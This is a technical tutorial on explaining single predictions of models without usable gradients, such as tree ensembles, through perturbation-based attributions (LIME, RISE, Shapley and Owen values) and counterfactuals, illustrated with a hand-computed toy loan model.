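# Explaining models that have no usable gradients: local attributions and counterfactuals

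## Models without usable gradients and the two ways to explain one prediction

In machine learning, a local explanation accounts for a single output of a model. For example, it might explain why a credit model gave one applicant a low score, or what would have had to be different for that applicant to get the loan. (A global explanation describes a model's behaviour across all inputs.) Two forms of local explanation are common. An *attribution* gives each input feature a number for how much it contributed to the prediction. A *counterfactual* is a changed version of the input for which the model gives a specified different result.

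Many methods for producing local attributions or counterfactuals rely on the model's gradient, which measures how the output responds to very small changes in the input. Many models in everyday use have no usable gradient. A bank may rent a model from a vendor and see only its answers, or it may run a model built from decision trees, whose output stays flat and then jumps as the input changes. A *black box* is a model that one can evaluate on chosen inputs but not inspect, and each evaluation is a *query*.

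### What a gradient gives an explainer

A model $f$ turns features $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ into a number. The partial derivative $\partial f / \partial x_j$ is the rate at which the output changes when feature $j$ changes slightly and the others stay fixed. The gradient $\nabla f(x)$ is the list of all $d$ partial derivatives. *Regression Trees Know Calculus* (2024) describes the gradient as showing how output relates to input over short distances.

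In a linear model, the partial derivatives are the coefficients. Practitioners often multiply each coefficient by the feature's value to see what drove a prediction. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) describes the gradient as the natural counterpart of those coefficients in a deep network. Computing the gradient takes little computation, because a single backward pass through the network gives all $d$ derivatives.

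*How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) explains a yes-or-no classifier's prediction for an input by the gradient of the predicted probability at that input. The sign of each entry shows whether a small increase in the feature raises or lowers the probability, and the absolute value shows how strongly. In one example, the positive class fills a triangle in a plane. The two coordinates are equally important over the whole dataset, but along two of the triangle's edges the classification depends almost entirely on one of them. The gradient shows this local difference, which a global importance ranking would average out.

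The gradient also points in the direction of steepest increase, and its negative points towards the other class. The sizes of its entries suggest an attribution and its direction suggests where to look for a counterfactual, so an explainer without the gradient lacks both of these guides.

### Gradients that are out of reach

The mildest case is a smooth model behind a remote interface. The user sends an input and gets back a score, while the weights stay with the provider. How often this happens is hard to say, but outside suppliers are common in finance at least. In a 2024 survey of UK financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, a third of all AI uses were third-party implementations, up from 17% in 2022, according to Financial Reporter's *75% of financial services firms using AI*. (Some of those firms may well have had more than query access.)

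Here the gradient exists and is merely hidden, and *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting* (2023) starts from the observation that queries can recover an estimate of it. The simplest estimate is a finite difference: raise feature $j$ by a small step $h$, query again, and compute

$$\frac{f(x + h e_j) - f(x)}{h},$$

where $e_j$ is the vector with 1 in position $j$ and 0 elsewhere. One query at $x$ and one per feature make $d + 1$ queries, which is nothing for a loan form with ten fields and a lot for an image of 100 by 100 pixels (10,001).

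Estimating gradients with finite differences requires an interface that returns a score. If the interface returns only a label, such as "refused", even a smooth model looks like a step function from outside. The label stays the same, and the finite difference is zero, unless the change in input crosses the decision boundary.

Pipelines are more complicated because they can combine models with and without usable gradients. Merrill, Ward and colleagues (2019), in *Generalized Integrated Gradients*, describe scoring systems from US loan underwriting that add the output of boosted trees to the output of a neural network. The systems then convert the sum into a rank among all applications, because lenders often want to approve a fixed percentage. The network has a usable gradient, but the trees contribute zero to the gradient at almost every input. Software that differentiates the sum therefore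 returns a vector that looks normal but leaves out everything the trees do, which is arguably worse than an error message.

### Gradients that exist and are empty

A decision tree sends an input left or right at each split by comparing one feature with a threshold, then returns the value stored in the leaf the input reaches. A small change to the input usually leaves it in the same leaf, so the output is *piecewise constant*, meaning that it is flat within regions of the input space and jumps at their boundaries. Its gradient is zero inside every region and does not exist on the boundaries. *FOCUS* (Lucic and Haned, 2019) traces this problem in tree ensembles (models that combine many trees) to two operations. The first is the indicator function at each split, which is 1 on one side of the threshold and 0 on the other. The second is the maximum that selects the winning class.

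Tree ensembles are still widely used. *TabTune* (2025) describes boosted trees as the de facto standard for tabular prediction in research and production. Tabular foundation models, which are neural networks pretrained on many tables, now win about 83% of the 189 classification tasks in the TabBench V2 benchmark. But *When trees still beat tabular foundation models* reports that trees still perform better on larger two-class datasets and on smaller ones with many categorical features.

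Hard thresholds in hand-written rules behave the same way as splits. The nearest-neighbour rule does too, because it gives an input the most common label among the $k$ closest training points, so its answer changes only when the set of neighbours changes. For this case, Baehrens and colleagues fitted a *surrogate*, a simpler or smoother model that imitates the one to be explained, and took the surrogate's gradient. They trained a four-neighbour rule to separate one species of iris from two others, then fitted a smooth classifier to its answers. The two other species share a label but received opposite explanations, petals smaller than the target species' for one and larger for the other. These gradients belong to the surrogate, so they hold for the neighbour rule only as far as the two models agree (the best fit had an error of 3%). Baehrens and colleagues also caution that fitting a surrogate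 in many dimensions takes care.

Smooth models can also have flat regions. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, a network with one feature. The output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays there. At $x = 2$ the derivative is zero, so a gradient explanation gives no credit to $x$, the only feature. This flattening, called saturation, is also routine in classifiers that end in a sigmoid, the S-shaped function $p = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ that converts a raw score $z$ (the logit) into a probability. The sigmoid's slope is $p(1-p)$. At $z = 6$ the probability is 0.9975 and the slope is about 0.0025, so every feature looks almost irrelevant where the model is most confident. *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (2026) avoids this by explaining the logit instead of the probability.

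Adding up gradients along a path solves the problem of saturation but not of piecewise constancy. In the one-feature network, the slope is 1 between $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, so Integrated Gradients, which adds up the gradients from 0 to 2, recovers the full change in output. A tree's output changes only at jumps, where there is no derivative to add, and Merrill and colleagues conclude that Integrated Gradients cannot handle boosted trees at all.

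### Levels of access

What an explainer can do instead depends on what he or she can get hold of.

| Access | What it provides | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | The decision for each query | Checking whether a changed input gets the desired result; searching for the decision boundary |
| Scores | A number for each query | Measuring how far each change moves the output; estimating the gradient of a smooth model |
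| Readable structure | Splits, thresholds and leaf values, or the weights | Finding the exact places where the output jumps, without searching |
| Training data | Examples of real inputs | Choosing a sensible comparison case; judging whether a changed input is realistic |

Access to a model's scores also gives its labels, and access to its structure gives both. Access to the training data does not depend on access to the model. A regulator may have a model's full code but no customer records, while an analyst inside a bank may have years of records but only a vendor's interface for querying the model.

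Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, sort counterfactual algorithms by a similar scheme. Of the 29 algorithms in their comparison table, 10 need only the prediction function, 9 need gradients, 8 need the model's complete internals, and 2 can work with either gradients or predictions. The 9 that need gradients include the original proposal by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. The title is accurate in that a lender can give an applicant a counterfactual without disclosing the model, but finding the counterfactual requires a differentiable model because the search uses derivatives.

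When a model's internals are accessible, it is generally worth using them. Artelt and Hammer (2019), in *On the computation of counterfactual explanations*, recommend doing so for counterfactuals, noting that finding good ones efficiently through queries alone can be very difficult.

### What the two explanations assert

Verma and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two with an applicant, Alice, whose bank turns down her mortgage. She may ask why, and be told "your credit score was too low", which gives her no action to take. She may also ask what to do differently, and be told "earn 10,000 dollars more", which does not identify the feature that was the main reason for the refusal.

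An attribution answers the "why", and it always does so by comparison. Formally it is a vector $(a_1, \dots, a_d)$ for an input $x$ relative to a *reference input* $x'$, the input against which the prediction is compared (much of the literature says "baseline"). Sundararajan and colleagues justify the reference by how people assign blame: to call something a cause is to imagine the case without it. Most methods aim for *completeness*, meaning that the attributions add up to the difference between the two predictions:

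$$\sum_{j=1}^{d} a_j = f(x) - f(x').$$

Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how that sum is divided among the features. Different rules for dividing it, such as the Shapley value from game theory, can give different attributions for the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey (2026) state in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and that a reported attribution means little without them.

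A counterfactual needs no reference input. In the standard formulation it is the solution of

$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = y',$$

where $d$ is a measure of distance, $y'$ is the desired result, and $x'$ now stands for the changed input. Researchers judge it by *validity* (it really gets the desired result), *proximity* (how near it is to the original) and *sparsity* (how few features it changes). *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2020) insists on the closest input, because a merely close one may include changes that do nothing. If it happens to alter the applicant's gender along with her income, she will reasonably think that gender played a part.

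The same work distinguishes claims about the model from claims about the world. "With a salary 5,000 euros higher you would have got the loan" is true of the model at the time of the query. But by the time the applicant earns that salary, she may be five years older or the lender may have changed its model, so she may still not get the loan.

Three criteria apply to both forms of explanation. *Fidelity* is how well an explanation agrees with what the model does. One query is enough to check whether a counterfactual is valid, but not to confirm an attribution. *Plausibility* is how likely an input is under the distribution of real data. It matters for a counterfactual that someone is supposed to act on, and also for attributions, because many methods query *hybrid inputs*, which take some feature values from the explained case and the rest from the reference. Some of these inputs may resemble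 nothing in the training data, and the model's outputs for them may be close to arbitrary. The third criterion is how many queries to the black box an explanation needs, because the provider may charge for each one or limit their rate.

### A loan model small enough to compute by hand

The following model is invented. It scores loan applicants on income (in thousands a year), debt ratio (in percent) and years in the current job, and its score is the sum of three small trees:

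- Tree 1 gives 0 if income is below 50. If income is at least 50, it gives 4 when the debt ratio is below 30 and 1 otherwise.
- Tree 2 gives 1 if years in job are at least 2, and 0 otherwise.
- Tree 3 gives 4 if the debt ratio is below 5, and 0 otherwise.

A score of 4 or more means approval. We want to explain the refusal of an applicant with income 40, debt ratio 40 and 1 year in the job. The reference input is an approved applicant with income 60, debt ratio 25 and 5 years in the job.

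| Input (income, debt ratio, years) | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant (40, 40, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | refused |
| Reference applicant (60, 25, 5) | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 | approved |
| Income changed (60, 40, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | refused |
| Debt ratio changed (40, 25, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | refused |
| Years changed (40, 40, 5) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | refused |
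| Income and debt ratio changed (60, 25, 1) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | approved |

The refused applicant sits inside a box: income below 50, debt ratio of at least 5, less than 2 years in the job. Everywhere in that box all three trees give 0. The nearest edges are 10 away in income, 35 in debt ratio and 1 in years, so a small enough change in any feature leaves the score at exactly 0, and

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial\,\text{income}} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial\,\text{debt ratio}} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial\,\text{years}} = 0.$$

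Yet all three features affect the score. Raising income to 60 adds a point, and so does raising years in the job to 5. Lowering the debt ratio to 25 adds nothing while income is 40, but once income is 60, the same change raises the score from 1 to 4. Multiplying each derivative by the difference between the two applicants gives every feature an attribution of zero, although completeness requires the attributions to sum to $0 - 5 = -5$.

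Finite differences do not help either. For income, a step of 5 gives a slope of 0, a step of 10 gives $1/10 = 0.1$, and a step of 20 gives $1/20 = 0.05$. The slope depends on the step and does not converge to a useful value as the step shrinks.

Counterfactuals still exist. Lowering the debt ratio to 4 yields a score of 4 and changes only one feature. Raising income to 50 and lowering the debt ratio to 29 also yields a score of 4. This changes two features, but the total change is 21 units instead of 36, if we count a thousand of income and a percentage point of debt as one unit each. Which is better advice depends on the distance measure and on whether real people with an income of 40 ever have a debt ratio of 4.

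The model approves an applicant exactly when income is at least 50 and the debt ratio is below 30, or when the debt ratio is below 5. The one point that tree 2 gives for years in the job never changes the decision. Someone with access to the scores would still attribute part of the score to years in the job, but someone who saw only the labels would find no effect, however many queries they made.

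## Choosing the output, the reference input and the features

Before an attribution algorithm runs, someone has to decide which output to explain, which reference input to compare against, what it means for a feature to be absent, and what counts as one feature. Many users leave these decisions to software defaults, but each one can change the result.

### Which output to explain

Attribution methods divide a single number among the features, so any other kind of output must first be converted to one. *ShapShift* (2026) suggests using the entropy of a probability distribution, or the size of a set of possible answers. Attributions computed this way explain the model's uncertainty rather than its answer. A ranking of search results is harder to reduce to a number, and *RankSHAP* (2024) notes that the classical Shapley framework does not directly apply to it.

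A credit model has at least four outputs we could explain: the label, the probability of default, the raw score and the applicant's rank. For the small loan model, we can compare the refused applicant (income 40, debt ratio 40, 1 year in the job) with the approved one (income 60, debt ratio 25, 5 years in the job) on both the score and the decision. The attributions below are Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over all orders in which the features can switch from their reference values to their actual ones.

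| Output | Income | Debt ratio | Years in job | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −2.5 | −1.5 | −1 | −5 |
| Decision (approved = 1, refused = 0) | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | −1 |

If income drops first, the score falls by 4 points and the rise in the debt ratio has no further effect. If the debt ratio rises first, the score falls by 3 points, and the drop in income then lowers it by 1 more. On average, income accounts for 2.5 points and the debt ratio for 1.5. Either change alone is enough for a refusal, so the two features share the credit for the decision equally. Years in the job lowers the score by 1 point in every order but never affects the decision. A letter that cited the applicant's short time in the job as a reason for the refusal would therefore be misleading, even though it did lower the score.

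Doubling every score would double every attribution, but no such rule holds for non-linear transformations. Suppose that a model's logit is 0 at the reference input, that feature A adds 2 to it and that feature B adds 4. On the logit scale, A's attribution is 2 whether or not B changes. On the probability scale, A raises the prediction from 0.50 to 0.88 if it changes first, but only from 0.982 to 0.998 if B has already changed, because the sigmoid flattens out. Averaging the two increases gives A an attribution of 0.20, and the same calculation gives B 0.30. A therefore has half as much credit as B on the logit scale and two thirds as much on the probability scale. If B had stayed at its reference value, A's attribution on the probability scale would have been 0.38.

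*Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) derives the same contrast for models with linear log odds. A feature's Shapley value depends only on that feature on the log-odds scale, but on all the features and their variance on the probability scale. In an additive model like the one with A and B, the features in a single prediction rank in the same order on both scales. The order can change when features interact, as in the loan model, where income ranks above the debt ratio for the score but equal to it for the decision. The order can also change when one summarises many predictions. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) found such a change between log odds and probabilities.

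Merrill and colleagues recommend explaining the quantity that the decision depends on. This is the application's rank for a lender who approves a fixed percentage of applications, the expected payoff for a lender who wants the best return, and the probability that a treatment works for a physician. They also warn against a shortcut for converting attributions of the raw score into attributions of the transformed score, because it assumes that features are statistically independent, which is almost never true of real data. Their recommendation seems right for explaining a decision to the person affected. For debugging, the raw score is often more useful, because the label changes only when the score crosses the threshold.

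Comparing two attribution methods also requires explaining the same model output with both. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) makes this a condition of its experiments, since otherwise differences between the attributions may come from the choice of output rather than from the methods.

### Which input to compare with

The reference input determines the question that an attribution answers.

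| Reference | Question | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One chosen input | Why this prediction and not that one? | The answer may depend heavily on the choice |
| The average of all inputs | How does this case differ from a typical one? | The averaged values may describe no possible case |
| A sample of real cases | Why this prediction and not the average prediction? | The average can hide comparisons that disagree |
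| Members of the other class | Why this result when those cases got the other one? | They may have little in common with the explained case |

Zero is a common default reference, and people often treat it as neutral. In the loan model, it describes an applicant with no income, no debt and no time in the job. Tree 3 gives this applicant 4 points for the low debt ratio, so the model approves the loan. Relative to this reference, the debt ratio gets −4 and accounts for the entire refusal. Income gets nothing because 0 and 40 are both below the threshold of 50. Relative to the approved applicant used earlier, income was the most important feature. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, compared eight versions of the Shapley value on five risk datasets and found that the feature rankings from an all-zero reference did not agree with those from references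 drawn from the data.

The average input and the average prediction are different references. The average of the two loan applicants has income 50, debt ratio 32.5 and 3 years in the job, and scores 2. The average of their scores is 2.5, which no applicant can have because the model gives only whole points. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) objects more generally that the usual attributions explain why the output is $f(x)$ rather than $\mathbb{E}[f(X)]$, even though the data may contain no case with that average output.

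The result also depends on the scale used for averaging. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) gives the example of log odds that are 0 or 4 with equal probability. Their average is 2. If we instead average the corresponding probabilities (0.5 and 0.982) and convert the average back to log odds, we get about 1.05.

*The Explanation Game* (2019) proposes choosing a reference distribution to match a specific question, then computing an attribution against each reference drawn from it. The mean of these attributions equals the attribution against the whole sample, but the individual attributions contain more information. With the zero applicant and the approved applicant as references, the mean attributions are −1.25 for income, −2.75 for the debt ratio and −0.5 for years. These means do not show that income is the main reason in one comparison and irrelevant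 in the other.

### A medical comparison of reference inputs

In *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) tested how much the reference matters for medical images. They trained classifiers on pressure maps of the oesophagus (manometry), chest X-rays with and without a collapsed lung, and brain scans with and without a tumour. They then used Integrated Gradients to explain 80, 263 and 277 diseased images respectively, changing only the reference. The classifiers were differentiable, so the study's percentages do not transfer to tree ensembles.

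The problem they describe does transfer. In manometry, a disease can show up as missing pressure, which the image records as values near zero. An all-zero reference has almost the same values there, so the image barely differs from the reference in the region that matters. Any method that switches features from their reference values to their actual values assigns zero attribution to a feature whose two values are the same.

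Geiger and colleagues ask for a reference that contains little evidence for the disease, is a plausible image, and is close to the image being explained. They therefore used either a variational autoencoder or a diffusion model to generate a healthy version of each image, and used this counterfactual as the reference. The table gives the percentage of the total attribution that fell outside the region marked as diseased, so lower is better.

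| Reference | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros (black) | 85 | 92 | 65 |
| All ones (white) | 88 | 90 | 84 |
| Blurred copy of the image | 89 | 87 | 81 |
| Random noise | 92 | 94 | 82 |
| 50 training images | 83 | 92 | 75 |
| 50 healthy training images | 82 | 92 | 74 |
| Generated healthy version (autoencoder) | 72 | 88 | 61 |
| Generated healthy version (diffusion) | 75 | 85 | 60 |

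Real healthy images worked hardly better as references than a random sample of training images. References that resemble the explained case in everything but class work better, so being in the other class is evidently not enough. The gain is large for manometry and small for X-rays, where a blurred copy works better than one of the two generators. Even with the best reference, 60 to 85% of the attribution falls outside the marked region.

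Agreement with the markings also differs from fidelity, because a classifier may use evidence that annotators did not mark. Geiger and colleagues tested this by deleting everything outside the marked region from an attribution map, then replacing pixels in the order of the remaining attributions. If the markings captured what the classifier uses, its confidence should have fallen quickly, but it did not on any of the datasets. Either the classifiers used other parts of the image or the replaced pixels disturbed them, and the experiment could not distinguish the two.

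### What it means for a feature to be absent

Attribution methods that need only queries work by comparing predictions with and without a feature. Most models accept only complete inputs, so "without" needs a definition. Let $S$ be the set of features that keep the values of the explained case, and $\bar S$ the remaining, absent features. A *value function* $v(S)$ gives the prediction to use when only the features in $S$ are present. Sarpong and Commey list three standard ones:

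$$v_{\text{ref}}(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})$$

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\right]$$

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\right]$$

The single-reference function fills the absent features with the values of one reference input, so it needs one query for each set $S$. The marginal function fills them with values from many real cases and averages the predictions, so 100 cases need 100 queries per set. It draws these values without regard to the values of the present features. The conditional function averages only over cases whose present features match those of the case being explained.

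The marginal and conditional functions agree if the features are independent, but otherwise they generally give different attributions. The conditional function is harder to compute because the conditional distribution is usually unknown. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) explains that one has to approximate this distribution for each set of present features. Looking up matching rows in the training data often fails, since few applicants have exactly the same income, and even fewer have both the same income and the same debt ratio.

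Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give a minimal example of the difference. Two features are either both 0 or both 1, with equal probability, and the model is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$. We can think of $x_1$ as having a job and $x_2$ as having a payslip. For an applicant with both, the value functions are:

| Present features | Marginal | Conditional |
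|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Job | 1 | 1 |
| Payslip | 0.5 | 1 |
| Job and payslip | 1 | 1 |

With marginal draws, the job gets 0.5 and the payslip 0. With conditional draws, each gets 0.25, although the model never uses the payslip. The payslip gets credit because having one shows that a person has a job.

The problem with marginal draws is that they can produce unrealistic inputs, and a model's behaviour on these may not be representative of its behaviour on real cases. Computing the marginal value for "payslip" requires querying the model about an applicant who has a payslip and no job, and no such person exists. This is harmless here because the model ignores the payslip. But consider a second model that gives the same answers for all real applicants and returns 5 for this impossible one. The marginal value for "payslip" rises to $(1 + 5)/2 = 3$, and the attributions become −0.75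 for the job and 1.25 for the payslip. Having a job now seems to count against the applicant, even though every real applicant with a job scores higher than every one without.

### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers disagree about which of the two value functions is right. Janzing and colleagues defend marginal draws with a causal argument. A program's inputs cause its output, however jobs and payslips are causally related in the world. An input's contribution is therefore the effect of setting it by hand, which leaves the other inputs unchanged. Drawing the other inputs from their usual distribution, without conditioning on the input that was set, gives that effect. On this view, the impossible applicant is a legitimate test, because the program would return an answer for him.

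The second model above shows why one might use conditional draws. If two models agree on everyone who could apply, it is odd for an explanation of a real decision to depend on the models' outputs for people who could not apply. Conditional draws avoid this, and they also suit researchers who are more interested in the world than in one particular model.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values depends on the purpose, and they test one application for each side. For the marginal side, they trained a logistic regression on LendingClub loans to predict default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and set up to ten of them to the average, one after another. The predicted log odds of default fell far more with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. This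 result is nearly guaranteed, because in a model with linear log odds the marginal Shapley value is $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, the feature's coefficient times its distance from the mean, which is exactly the change caused by setting the feature to its mean. The test does show that some applicants who followed the conditional ranking would change features that have little or no effect on the model.

For the second application, they took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one of several correlated features and drop the rest. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes because it gave credit to correlated genes that the Lasso had dropped. Another remedy is to fit an Elastic Net instead, a linear model that spreads its coefficients over correlated features,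 so that the marginal attributions spread the credit as well.

Conditional credit for unused features can also help to uncover proxies. Chen and colleagues trained a mortality model on health survey data from 25,535 people, leaving out body mass index. Conditional Shapley values still gave body mass index credit because it correlates with features such as waist circumference. An auditor could use the same method to look for hidden dependence on a protected characteristic, although a simple correlation analysis may also work. One drawback is that adding body mass index to the list of explained features lowered the credit given to the others, even though the model had not changed.

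Marginal draws seem better for explaining a decision to the person it affects, because a refusal letter would be false if it cited a feature the model never uses. Chen and colleagues also consider being true to the model the best choice for most explanations, and according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used program for tree models, use marginal draws by default. Marginal draws can still produce impossible hybrid inputs. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers an alternative that follows the causal relationships between features, but the user has to know them. It is often easier to choose references close to the explained case, or to treat inseparable features as one.

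### What counts as one feature

If job and payslip become one feature, the only two sets left are "none" and "both", with values of 0.5 and 1. The combined feature gets 0.5 under either value function. It also gets 0.5 for the model that returned 5 for the impossible applicant, because the calculation no longer queries that applicant. However, the explanation no longer shows which of the two the model uses.

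Some features almost always need to be grouped. Many models represent a category such as housing status as several *one-hot* columns, one for "owner", one for "tenant" and so on, with a 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the others. Switching these columns separately can produce applicants who are both owners and tenants, or who have no housing status. The columns should therefore switch together and receive one attribution.

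For images and text, grouping features also reduces the number of queries. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, but only 100 if we divide it into patches of 10 by 10. Larger groups also give more realistic inputs. Deleting whole sentences from a text usually leaves something readable, while deleting single words tends to leave broken sentences. The drawback is that larger groups make the explanation coarser.

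Binning also changes the attribution. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) shows that, for one common Shapley method, rounding ages before they enter the model gives the same attributions as leaving the model unchanged and rounding the ages in both the explained case and the references.

When features form natural groups but a user wants a number for each feature, the *Owen value* is an option. It averages a feature's effect only over orders that finish one group before starting the next. Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*, use it for bank forecasts that change because the loan portfolio, the economic scenario and the models have all changed. For $m$ groups of sizes $k_1, \dots, k_m$, the Owen value of feature $i$ is

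$$\psi_i = \frac{1}{m! \, k_1! \cdots k_m!} \sum_{\pi} \left[ v(P_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi}) \right],$$

where $\pi$ runs over the permitted orders and $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of features that come before $i$. The values within a group add up to the Shapley value that the group would receive as a single feature, so the detailed figures always match the group totals.

The Owen value needs fewer evaluations because it skips most mixtures of half-switched groups. Mei and Lin bound the number of distinct sets by

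$$2^m + 2^{m-1} \sum_{g=1}^{m} \left(2^{k_g} - 2\right).$$

For 12 features in 4 groups of 3, this comes to 208 sets, compared with 4,096 for the ordinary Shapley value.

The Owen value needs less computation because it uses a different rule from the Shapley value, and the two can give different results. Suppose a model awards 6 points only if income, payslip and debt ratio all pass, and compare an applicant who passes on all three with a reference who passes on none. The Shapley value gives each feature 2 points. If income and payslip form a group, the Owen value gives 3 points to the debt ratio and 3 to the group, which is 1.5 each for income and payslip. The debt ratio's credit rises by half even though the model hasn't changed, so Mei and Lin recommend fixing the groups before looking at the attributions. Where some hybrid inputs would make no sense, they advise either merging the dependent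 features into one or arranging them in a justified hierarchy. A hierarchy only partly solves the problem, because the Owen value still switches features one at a time within each group.

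## Attribution by perturbing features: local surrogates and Shapley values

Computing an attribution starts with choosing the output, the reference input and the features. Without a usable gradient, the usual next step is to change some features, query the model and record how the output changes. LIME fits a linear model to these outputs, while Shapley methods average the effect of switching each feature. The two are closely related, because a linear fit with the right weights returns the Shapley values.

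### LIME and the width of the neighbourhood

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) explains a prediction with a linear surrogate that only has to imitate the model near one input. Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced it in 2016. For a row of a table, a basic version works as follows:

1. Draw inputs $z_1, \dots, z_n$ around the explained input $x$, for instance by adding normally distributed noise to each numerical feature.
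2. Query the model for $f(z_1), \dots, f(z_n)$.
3. Give each draw a weight that falls with its distance from $x$, such as $\pi(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2 / w^2)$.
4. Fit a linear model $g$ with few non-zero coefficients by minimising

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} \pi(z_k)\,\big(f(z_k) - g(z_k)\big)^2 + \Omega(g),$$

where $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty on the number or size of the coefficients.

5. Report the coefficients as the attribution.

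For images and text, the first step removes random patches or words instead of adding noise. The user can set the number of queries $n$, often a few thousand, independently of the number of features.

The result depends heavily on how far the draws spread. The refused loan applicant has income 40, debt ratio 40 and 1 year in the job. Suppose we sample income and debt ratio around these values, each with a standard deviation of 5, and keep years in the job at 1. Only about 2.3% of draws then reach the income threshold of 50. With 100 draws per run, about one run in ten has no draws that reach it, so every score is 0 and every coefficient is zero. In most other runs, the fit depends on a handful of draws, so the coefficients change noticeably from run to run.

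More draws remove this noise, but the width still matters. For independent, normally distributed features, the fitted slope has a simple form: each jump contributes its average size times the density of draws at its threshold. If only income varies, with standard deviation $\sigma$, the slope is

$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{10}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and 10 is the distance to the threshold. This slope is close to zero for small $\sigma$, peaks at $\sigma = 10$ and then falls again. The next table lets income and the debt ratio both vary and gives the slopes that an unpenalised fit approaches with unlimited draws.

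| Standard deviation of both features | Slope for income | Slope for debt ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.012 | −0.001 |
| 10 | 0.036 | −0.012 |
| 20 | 0.034 | −0.034 |
| 40 | 0.021 | −0.039 |

At a width of 5, the debt ratio looks irrelevant. At 20 it matters as much as income, and at 40 it matters nearly twice as much, because many draws now reach a debt ratio of 5, the third tree's threshold. But about one draw in six at that width also has a negative income.

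The weights in step 3 also change the width, because weighting normal draws by the Gaussian formula above is equivalent to sampling from a narrower normal distribution. If $w = \sigma$, the effective standard deviation is $\sigma/\sqrt{3}$, or 58% of the original. Some implementations also centre the draws on the training data instead of the input being explained.

Shrinking the width makes the coefficients converge to the gradient if the model is smooth, but to zero if it is piecewise constant, so in the second case there is no correct width. The user has to decide which changes count as local, such as a plausible raise for this applicant, and should check whether the feature ranking stays the same when the width is halved or doubled.

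### Random masks for images

RISE, which Vitali Petsiuk, Abir Das and Kate Saenko introduced in 2018, skips the linear fit. It draws a coarse random grid of zeros and ones, enlarges it smoothly to the size of the image with a random shift, and multiplies the image by this mask. After a few thousand queries, each pixel receives the average class score over the masks, weighted by how visible the pixel was:

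$$a_j = \frac{1}{n\,\mathbb{E}[M_j]} \sum_{k=1}^{n} f(x \odot M^{(k)})\, M^{(k)}_j .$$

Here $M^{(k)}_j$ is the value of the $k$-th mask at pixel $j$, and $\odot$ multiplies image and mask pixel by pixel. The smooth, shifted masks avoid hard edges, which could themselves affect a classifier.

The resulting map ranks the pixels but is not complete. We can see this by applying the same averaging to the loan model, where we keep each feature of the approved applicant or replace it with the refused applicant's value, with equal probability. The averages are 3 for income, 2.5 for the debt ratio and 2.25 for years. They add up to 7.75, although the two applicants' scores differ by 5. Even a feature that the model ignored would get 1.75, the average score over all masks.

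### The Shapley value

Shapley values, by contrast, are complete. For features $N = \{1, \dots, d\}$ and a value function $v$, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The bracket is the *marginal contribution* of $i$, the change in output when $i$ switches after the features in $S$ have switched. The fraction is the share of all $d!$ orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

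To keep the numbers positive, we now go from the refused applicant (40, 40, 1) to the approved reference applicant (60, 25, 5). Let $v(S)$ be the score when the features in $S$ have the approved applicant's values and the others have the refused applicant's. Swapping the two applicants would flip every sign.

| Features switched before income | Weight | Score before | Score after | Contribution of income |
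|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Debt ratio | 1/6 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Years | 1/6 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Debt ratio and years | 1/3 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

The weighted sum for income is $1/3 + 4/6 + 1/6 + 4/3 = 2.5$. The same calculation gives 1.5 for the debt ratio and 1 for years, for a total of 5. These values are the refused applicant's earlier score attributions with the signs reversed.

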